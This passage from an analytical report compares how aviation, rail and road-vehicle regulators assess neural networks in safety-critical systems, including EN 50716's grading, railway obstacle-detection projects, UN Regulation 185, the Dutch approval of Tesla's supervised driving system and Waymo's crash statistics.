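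The FAA's objection that the draft stresses process over the finished model has some merit. People can read a conventional program to check that a careful process led to a sound product. A careful process is weaker evidence that a neural network is sound, since people can't read a network in the same way. For example, a test of the MLEAP project's finished speech model showed that it failed on recordings from other airports, which good training records would not have revealed.

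The committee could reply that testing has limits too, which is why aviation turned to process evidence. The committee also emphasizes performance thresholds, which suggests that the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

The FAA's own list of what to measure also has a weakness. It includes precision, expected error, sensitivity, level of confidence, completeness of the data and the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA calls behaviour "intended" if the input is inside the operational design domain and "unintended" if it is outside. Suppose the altitude network stays silent when the aircraft is 400 feet too high with the landing gear down. If the domain includes flight with the gear down, this silence is wrong but still counts as intended behaviour, and a test would expose it only if the team had included such a case. The definition therefore can't replace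 the search for functions nobody asked for, because they can operate entirely inside the domain.

The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and it aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a new target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material and worked examples due in June 2027. The delay is a problem for EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking. EASA also insists that the standard cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and draw on experience from real certification projects.

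| Document | Status in late 2026 | Highest assurance level for a network |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, 2024 issue | Guidance that EASA applies project by project | C |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Still a proposal in early December | No announced change |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Not stated in EASA's summary |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, with criteria left to issue papers | No fixed ceiling, but low levels first |
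| Issue paper for the Collins network | Approved | D |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft in late October | C |

### Weaker evidence or different evidence

Both authorities say they expect as much safety as before. EASA told the conference in September 2026 that "introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." The FAA wrote in its roadmap that the existing regulations "are expected to be adequate for the safety of learned AI implementations."

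These statements concern how safe an aircraft must be, but leave open how strong the evidence is that a network makes it that safe. The regulators may be accepting weaker evidence and limiting the harm by keeping networks out of critical functions, or they may be asking for a different kind of evidence that is as strong as the usual kind.

The Collins case fits the second description. Conventional software at level D doesn't need a traceable low-level design or structural coverage, so the network was not excused from either. Collins also had to describe the network's training data, which has no equivalent in an ordinary program. If anything, the FAA learned more about this network than it normally would about a level D program.

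The ceiling at level C is easier to explain if the authorities consider learning assurance weaker than the evidence it replaces, since they would otherwise have little reason to exclude levels A and B. Even if they are only being careful with a method that has no track record, a certifier has to treat evidence of unknown strength as weak. Littlewood and Strigini calculated a one-in-twelve chance of failure after ten successes. The same reasoning gives a one-in-two chance for an observer with no prior opinion and no completed projects to go on. Engineers have some prior knowledge of machine learning, so the real odds are probably better, but nobody can say by how much.

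Testing is another way to examine the ceiling. The table applies the 3/n rule to the failure rates for each level, assuming that a single network is responsible for the whole failure condition.

| Level | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about 4 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | about 34 years |
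| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | about 3,400 years |

The ceiling falls where testing stops being practical, though neither authority gives this as its reason. At level D, a team can measure a network's reliability directly and hardly needs to know how it works. At level C, it could still measure reliability directly for a function that a simulator reproduces faithfully, such as an alert with a few numerical inputs, and the evidence might well be as strong as traced requirements and statement coverage. This is much harder to claim for a camera system, because the result depends on whether the simulated images contain everything that affects the network in service. The joint standard would allow both the alert and the camera system at level C.

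Above level C, the authorities need evidence other than failure counts. The FAA estimated in 2024 that, with focused research, harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. Some networks already have stronger evidence than the level C limit reflects. A small collision avoidance network with a safety net agrees with its table at every grid point, while a network that reads signs through a camera is supported only by test results. The limit excludes both from level B because it is based only on assurance level.

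## What railway standards accept

Aviation's draft standard allows neural networks up to level C. In rail, CENELEC advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level. This advice, given in one row of a table in EN 50716, is not an absolute ban.

### Five grades of recommendation

EN 50716 lists software techniques in tables and grades each one separately for basic integrity and for SIL 1 to 4.

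| Grade | What the developer has to do | Example at SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Use the technique | Dividing the program into modules |
| Highly recommended | Use it, or record why an alternative will do | Defensive programming |
| Recommended | Consider it as part of a package | Tests based on guessing likely errors |
| No recommendation | Decide freely | Error-correcting codes |
| Not recommended | Avoid it, or record the reasons for using it | Artificial intelligence and machine learning |

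Machine learning is item 13 in the table on software architecture. The table gives no recommendation for or against it at basic integrity and lists it as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4.

A developer may therefore still use a network at SIL 4 if the project's quality plan explains why, but convincing the assessor is difficult. If a team uses one of the combinations of techniques that CENELEC has approved in advance, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the team applied it correctly. None of the approved combinations for architecture includes machine learning, so a team that uses a network must persuade the assessor that its choice is justified.

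The traceability row may well exclude neural networks from SIL 3 and 4 more firmly than the row that names them. It has the same grades as in EN 50128, so a team could in principle justify an alternative to tracing the weights at SIL 1 and 2, but not at SIL 3 and 4.

The older standards were less explicit than EN 50716. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) notes that EN 50128 and its companion standards do not consider functions that depend on machine learning. According to Milburn and Erskine (2019), IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, had "no recommendation" on AI at SIL 1 and advised against it only at higher levels. EN 50716 is stricter at SIL 1 and also gives its reasons.

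### CENELEC's reasons

The reasons are in an annex that offers guidance and sets no requirements. Training skips the step-by-step breakdown of requirements that conventional checking relies on. The annex treats the program that defines the network's layout, the training algorithm and the software that runs the finished network as ordinary software, which a team can develop to the usual rules. The trained weights are what remains, and CENELEC sees four hard problems with them:

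- The training data may leave out a situation that later occurs on the railway.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows what the tests covered, and static analysis cannot fill the gap.
- A network is useful because it handles cases that nobody specified, which leaves nothing to validate those cases against.
- A network learns correlations instead of causes, so a small change to an image can completely change the answer.

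CENELEC is not yet confident that any technique, existing or in development, can solve these problems. That seems right for a network that reads camera images. The second problem is overstated for small networks with a few numerical inputs, since Katz and colleagues analysed the structure of the collision avoidance networks and proved properties of them. But the table gives a network with two units the same grade as one with millions.

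### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI. The draft "does not introduce new technical requirements" and keeps the four problems and the "not recommended" grades, but it drops a sentence that said AI components were limited to industries without rigorous software verification.

The draft's main clarification is that the architecture table covers functions that run on the railway and does not apply directly to tools that help produce source code or configuration data. A team could use a language model to draft the code of a SIL 4 signalling system, subject to the standard's rules on tools, although the standard advises against putting a learned model into the system itself. The two cases differ because engineers can read, trace and test the drafted code, whatever produced it. For cloud tools whose models keep changing, the draft suggests recording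 versions and perhaps keeping local copies, so that the team can reproduce its results years later.

The committee deliberately kept the changes small because it considers standards for checking AI in safety-critical fields too immature to justify looser rules. It hopes clearer wording will encourage developers to use AI where it is safe.

The enquiry closed on 26 June 2026, three weeks after voting closed in Serbia, one of CENELEC's members. A catalogue entry lists the draft as unpublished, with a publication date of 25 April 2027. The 2023 grades therefore still apply, and they will continue to apply after publication unless the committee changes its mind.

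### Trains that have to see

Driverless metros have run for decades without a neural network or any similar system monitoring the track. Their tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and objects away from the trains. An ordinary railway line has level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers, and someone has to look out for them. If there are no staff on board, which the industry calls grade of automation 4 (GoA 4), a machine has to do it.

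Existing equipment protects against some other hazards. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) notes that an independent system already protects trains from overspeeding, and it takes such barriers into account when assigning SILs to automatic driving functions. But a speed limiter cannot detect a car on a level crossing, and a freight train travelling at 120 km/h needs about 1,100 metres to stop if it decelerates at 0.5 m/s².

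Gleirscher and colleagues calculate what obstacle detection would have to achieve on freight trains up to that speed. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. The figure is unofficial because the railway standards did not yet cover such trains.

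They assume that an obstacle, or an image too poor to use, comes up twice a day, which is 1/12 per hour. They also conclude from published results that no camera-based detector of the time missed fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their worked example. A single detector would then miss an obstacle every 12 or 13 days:

1/12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0033 per hour

To meet the limit alone, it could miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000.

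The design therefore uses six detectors, or channels, arranged in three modules. Each module pairs a neural network with a conventional image-processing program and reports an obstacle if either detects one. The modules vote, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If the channels fail independently, the train hits the obstacle only when all six miss it.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit |
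|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times too high |
| One module (two channels) | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Three modules (six channels) | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times below |

(The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which doesn't match its own inputs. The final figure is unaffected.)

Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is "already certifiable today". That conclusion depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If some kind of obstacle, such as a person in dark clothes under a bridge at night, defeats all six channels for the same reason on more than one occasion in 830,000, the system exceeds the limit, however good the channels are otherwise. By the 3/n rule, ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 2.5 million independent test images without a joint miss.

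They propose two tests to avoid such numbers, but neither seems to succeed. The first is meant to find kinds of obstacle that a network never learned. The team sorts the obstacle images that the network recognises into classes, then draws random test images until every class has appeared. With 100 equally common classes, this takes about 520 images on average. But an overlooked class that makes up one in 830,000 obstacles will take 830,000 images on average to appear, however the team counts the other classes.

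The other test compares the pixels that most influenced each channel's output. If there is no statistical link between the two sets of pixels, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels make their mistakes independently. But two channels can use different parts of a picture and still both miss a dark figure against a dark background. The test also relies on explanations of the network's answers, and those explanations can be wrong.

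The analysis also does not estimate how often the train would stop unnecessarily. Its model generates only obstacles and poor images, never a clear track. A false alarm from any one of the six channels can stop the train, so one false alarm per channel per day could cause up to six unnecessary stops a day.

Under EN 50129, the railway standard for electronic signalling systems, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, but not against design errors or imperfect learning. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which takes such errors into account.

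### Attempts to build a case

The most thorough attempt to reconcile a learned detector with railway approval requirements was probably safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train. It ran from 2022 to 2024 with 17 partners and a budget of about €23 million, according to RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies*.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), of Siemens, describe the method in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The project listed 22 ways in which machine learning could undermine safety, such as wrong labels or a lack of robustness. For each one, engineers wrote specific goals for the train, turned them into verifiable requirements, and chose evidence to show they were met. For example, the network has to be robust to fog and heavy rain on a regional line but not inside a factory. Experts often had to use their judgement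 to set numerical thresholds, because nobody could work out how much a given weakness in the network would affect the train's safety.

For 17 of the 22 concerns, the project identified suitable tests, reviews or documents. That count may be generous. It includes a lack of explainability, which the project would address with explanation methods of the kind that Adebayo and colleagues found unreliable. The project set aside one more concern as irrelevant, on the grounds that people on the track will not change much during a train's lifetime. It could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

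- differences between synthetic and real images
- unreliable behaviour in rare cases
- uncertainty in the model's answers
- changes in the input data during service

All four concern how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which is the first problem on CENELEC's list. The project had a structured argument for everything else, but not for this behaviour, where it was most needed.

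Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn* reports that the partners from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, prepared a conceptual assessment. DIN's *safe.trAIn* describes the driverless system as a concept that the project validated in a virtual test field, but neither this validation nor the TÜV assessment amounts to an approval.

Another German project, KI-LOK, added a conventional checker to a network that recognises shunting signals. The checker looks for two shapes of the right size and angle. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) reports that, on generated images, the checker cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3 but also reduced correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) reports running the network and checker in a simulated shunting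 yard, 500 times in each configuration.

| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance travelled (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Map of signal positions | 82.8% | 248 |
| Map and checker | 63.0% | 217 |

Without safeguards, the train was completely safe because it stopped almost at once for a signal that wasn't there. The map prevented such stops by making the train ignore signals in unexpected places. It also made the train stop if it recognised no signal where one should be. Adding the checker made the whole system more dangerous. Although the checker was excellent at removing false detections, it also rejected many correct detections of stop signals, and the train could then run past them.

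Trains have since run on real track with no driver at the controls. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes a demonstration of technical feasibility on an open network, in which a train started itself up, tested its systems and drove off. The project, AutomatedTrain, covers trips without passengers to and from sidings at no more than 40 km/h, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme.

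No learned function appears to have been approved for safety-related rail service. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, of the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (October 2026) found no standard route to certification.

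### Whether to keep networks out

The case for CENELEC's position is that EN 50716 works because assessors can check what suppliers claim. If suppliers could replace traced requirements with a good test score, assessors would have to decide case by case what score was high enough, with no agreed method and under commercial pressure to approve. The results so far support this caution, because the most favourable calculation assumes an independence that nobody has demonstrated, and a €23 million project could not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Waiting also sacrifices less in rail than it might elsewhere, because trains already have drivers.

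Lefebvre Renard and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis, including that models with 80% to 99% accuracy fall far short of the SIL targets, but they want the opposite outcome. They argue that other industries have developed usable methods for robustness, explainability and defining operating conditions, and that railways lack clear guidelines for applying them. Without such guidelines, a supplier doesn't know what evidence would be enough and has little reason to pay for producing it.

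Keeping a neural network off a train can also reduce safety. Drivers miss obstacles too, and nobody requires them to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a network detected obstacles better than a driver at night, excluding it would allow some collisions that it could have prevented.

That argument is strongest for a network that helps a driver. Suppose a driver overlooks 10% of obstacles and a network misses 4%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2%, still a fivefold improvement on the driver alone. The same correlation would invalidate the calculation for the six-channel freight train, where joint misses must be about as rare as one in a million.

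EN 50716 could allow such an aid in some cases. If the railway's safety case already holds without the network, the network might need only basic integrity, a level at which the standard does not advise against machine learning. The operator would still have to show that false alarms don't cause dangerous braking and that drivers keep watching the track instead of relying on the network to warn them.

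## What road vehicle regulators accept

Learned systems already drive cars without a human driver. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The best-documented neural network in aviation only suggests cruising altitudes. Road engineers don't understand their networks any better than aviation engineers understand theirs. Networks do more on the road mostly because of the law, the risk people already accept in ordinary driving, and a car's ability to stop.

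### Approval before or after sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards but doesn't approve designs before sale. It can investigate vehicles already on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can therefore comply whether a person or software drives it. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

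European countries require *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle type or component before anyone may sell it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year.

Much of NHTSA's recent work on automated vehicles concerns rules that assume a human driver. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a study of how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional designs. The agency has also proposed that vehicles without manual controls need not display the selected gear. Such changes would make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel, but they add no evidence about the software that replaces the driver.

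Car designers also have a fallback that is unavailable for many aircraft functions. A car in trouble can usually brake to a halt within seconds, whereas an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Stopping can still be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing or in a fast lane.

People also accept far more risk on roads than in airliners. Traffic kills roughly 1.1 Americans per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about three deaths in ten million hours, some 300 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. The two figures count different things, but a system that only has to match human drivers has a much easier target.

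### What the standards ask about the network

Suppose a car's neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a surfboard, and the car hits the pedestrian. This can happen even though the processor works and the code does its arithmetic correctly.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it would contribute little when a hazard arises without one. For conventional software, it calls for traced requirements, reviews and coverage, with more rigour at higher ASILs. The 2018 edition has no specific rules for trained weights. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the standard assumes engineers can specify each component and divide the software into a stable hierarchy. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such hierarchy.

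Developers can partly avoid the problem by dividing a safety requirement between two independent elements. ISO 26262 allows an ASIL D requirement to be split into two ASIL B requirements, or into one ASIL D requirement and one that needs only ordinary quality management. The neural network can take the quality-managed requirement if conventional software can enforce the original requirement alone. This works well for a limit on acceleration. To protect a pedestrian, however, the conventional software would have to detect people by itself.

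ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual silhouette, that expose a weakness in the design. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. They can address the known ones by changing the design and testing it again. For the unknown ones, they drive long distances, run varied simulations and set a limit on how often problems may occur. For example, if a team allows one needless emergency stop in 10 million kilometres, then by the 3/n rule it needs to drive about 30 million kilometres without one.

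Under ISO 21448, the developer has to know when the network fails and how often. Knowing why it fails would help them predict failures in other situations, such as a pedestrian carrying a ladder, but they can meet their target without knowing this.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The developer turns the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component, including measurable properties such as robustness. The developer also sets requirements for the data, analyses possible causes of error, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In the surfboard example, a reviewer could ask whether the dataset's requirements cover people carrying large objects. The specification sets no universal pass mark for accuracy, so the developer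 has to justify the one it chooses.

UL 4600, the American standard that Gleirscher and colleagues used for their driverless train, is organised around the safety case. The safety case must address long lists of topics, including machine learning, and the standard calls for independent assessment. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements taken during operation to show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, if the developer claims that the network misses at most one pedestrian in a million, it needs a way to notice when the network misses more. What the developer must know about the network depends on the claims it makes in the safety case, so a developer that relies on a monitor can claim less about the network itself.

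A newer guide covers the design and testing of systems that drive without constant supervision. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it exempts any system already in operation or under development when the guide came out. This probably includes most of the driverless cars now on the road.

A developer could probably satisfy the last three of these standards without explaining what any unit in its network does. All of them are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

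### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a parallel *global technical regulation* is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt the parallel text into national law, and may decline if it gives the UN written reasons. American manufacturers therefore have no new duties until NHTSA acts.

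The rules require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, according to UN News (2026). The manufacturer must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. It must demonstrate safe driving in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and then monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

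All of this goes into a safety case, which the authority must judge. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics.

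That choice is reasonable, because a manufacturer could tune its network to pass any fixed list of tests. But it gives a road authority a harder job than an aviation authority has with ordinary software under DO-178C, which lists objectives that an applicant either meets or doesn't. The road authority has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and authorities in two countries could reach different conclusions about the same argument. In March 2026, the drafters were still working on guidance for interpreting the text, and China's representative described a national regulation that uses the UN draft as a base and adds more detailed provisions.

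An audit of a safety management system also examines the organisation more than the car. An auditor can find out who has the authority to delay a release, or whether reports of near misses reach the engineers who can act on them. These findings are process evidence, which has the same weakness for trained networks here as it does in aviation.

### The European Union's own rules

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two points, and automated parking. The Commission reasoned that these systems are too complex to assess by tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

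The information document that a manufacturer submits shows how much of the design the authority expects to see. It includes the operating conditions, the sensors, a diagram of the software architecture, the fallback strategy and the test results. One item is the "means by which the realization of ADS [automated driving system] logic is determined". This item comes closest to covering how a network reaches its decisions, and a manufacturer might answer it by describing how it trained the network.

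Until recently, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under this scheme. This restricted how many vehicles could have a given failure, whereas EASA's level C ceiling in aviation restricts how much harm a network's failure could cause. The European Commission began lifting the limit in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), starting with automated parking.

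Cars that park themselves may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The tests include placing an object behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The manufacturer specifies this "smallest relevant object", which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Read literally, this definition could let a car that can't detect a crawling child pass with a larger dummy. An authority that notices the problem can prevent it, because it sets the pass criteria and can demand extra tests.

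### Tesla's exemption

Tesla's supervised driving system steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. The driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take the wheel. Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

Some functions of Tesla's system don't fit the existing rules for driver assistance, so Tesla applied under an exemption for new technology. According to Traficom, Finland's transport agency, an applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. In April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted an approval valid in the Netherlands.

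According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW tested the system for more than 18 months, with more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. This is a good comparison because it doesn't credit the system for a newer car's brakes and airbags. RDW's own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also requires monthly reports on the system instead of the usual annual ones.

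In its explanation, RDW attributes the system's safety largely to strict monitoring of the driver and doesn't mention any examination of the network itself. RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems when it issued the approval, but in its June explanation called it "at least as safe", which is closer to what the exemption requires.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because RDW treats parts of the file as commercially sensitive. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, and that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. Reuters found the evidence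 thinner than Tesla claims, according to *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026). None of this shows that the system is dangerous, but because the public can't read the whole file, its trust in RDW's review depends heavily on the regulator's reputation for independence.

The most specific dispute concerned speed. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a change that cut the permitted margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowered the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. Regulators could dispute this margin because it is a number that anyone can read,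 question and check after the change, whereas the part of the network that recognises a cyclist has no comparable number for them to negotiate over.

Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings and may vote on 15 December. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval.

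| | Management system | Argument for safety | Tests | Reports from service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No audit before sale | None required before sale | Manufacturer certifies compliance with vehicle standards | Certain crashes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audited | Safety case | Simulation, track and road | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Required | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Set scenarios and the manufacturer's own validation | Required |
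| Dutch approval of Tesla's system | Not described by RDW | At least equivalent safety | RDW's track and road tests, plus Tesla's data | Monthly |

### How many miles are enough

All these schemes give weight to what happens on the road, and a company with a large fleet might argue that its record makes design evidence unnecessary. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving that would take in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. The formula is the one behind the 3/n rule:

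n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The same calculation gives much shorter distances for less serious outcomes. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| Outcome | US average per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
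| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

These distances apply only if the fleet never has the outcome in question, which becomes unlikely over so many miles even for a very good system. If the fleet's death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish a car's safety before it goes on sale. The 275 million miles they calculated it would take is 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour, far less than the billions of hours in Butler and Finelli's argument about aircraft software. A company with thousands of cars already on the road can drive that far, so the statistical approach that fails for flight controls can work for cars, at least after deployment.

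Tesla's Dutch record covers about 24 million kilometres, driven with the system by nearly 40,000 cars by June 2026. RDW reports no "relevant incidents" over that distance. At the US rates above, average drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over the same distance, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of safety. They would also cause about 11 reported injuries, but RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant incidents". If the term includes every injury, a clean record is impressive. If it includes only crashes that RDW blames on the system, the record is much weaker. In either case, the record reflects the combined performance of the system and an attentive driver.

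### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have no human driver, so none of their safety record can be credited to one. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Fortune reports that Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo researchers described the method in an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They count Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports the company must file with NHTSA. They take human crashes from police records in the same cities and adjust for the streets where Waymo drives most.

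Chance can't explain a difference of this size. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82% reduction leaves 180. Random variation in a count of 180 is about 26 either way, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison matters more, because police records miss some injury crashes. Researchers commonly correct for this using an NHTSA estimate that 32% go unreported. If Waymo's latest benchmark includes that correction, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74%.

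The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, while the UN rules require the performance of a competent driver. If competent drivers have half the average number of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction against the average becomes a 64% reduction against them. With both adjustments applied, Waymo's rate would still be roughly half that of competent drivers.

Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a fair reason for caution, though outsiders can examine the crash reports. Insurance data support the same conclusion. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for the driverless cars. That study isn't fully independent either, but it uses different records from the crash reports, and liability claims take fault into account.

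The record is much less informative about deaths. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. A human driver in the Waymo's place could hardly have prevented it. A count that ignores fault includes that death, and even one death in 270 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. Waymo may well be much safer than human drivers in this respect too, but it hasn't driven enough miles to prove it.

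On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

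None of the closure incidents would count as an injury crash. But people work in construction closures, so a car that drives into one may avoid injuring someone only by luck. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only about a year earlier, and most of its miles come from city streets. A long record on those streets is weak evidence about a closed freeway, where mistakes happen at much higher speeds.

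It also matters that several cars entered the closure, because cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. People who misread traffic cones tend to misread them in different ways, and many drivers get it right. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The calculations above treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for scattered collisions but would be badly wrong for a storm or a faulty update that affected the whole fleet on the same day.

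An engineer who could read the design might have asked in advance how the car recognises a closed lane and what it does when the cones don't match the map, but nothing in the mileage record pointed to these questions.

### New software, old miles

Waymo drove its 270 million miles with more than one version of its software. Companies continually retrain their networks and change the surrounding code. Under a strict reading of the 3/n rule, the count would return to zero after each change, as it does for service-history credit in aviation.

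A cumulative average can also hide a bad update. Suppose a new version has four times as many injury crashes per mile as the old one and drives the next 10 million miles. The fleet's cumulative reduction in injury crashes per mile, compared with human drivers, would fall only from 82% to 80%, even though the new version's own reduction is 28%.

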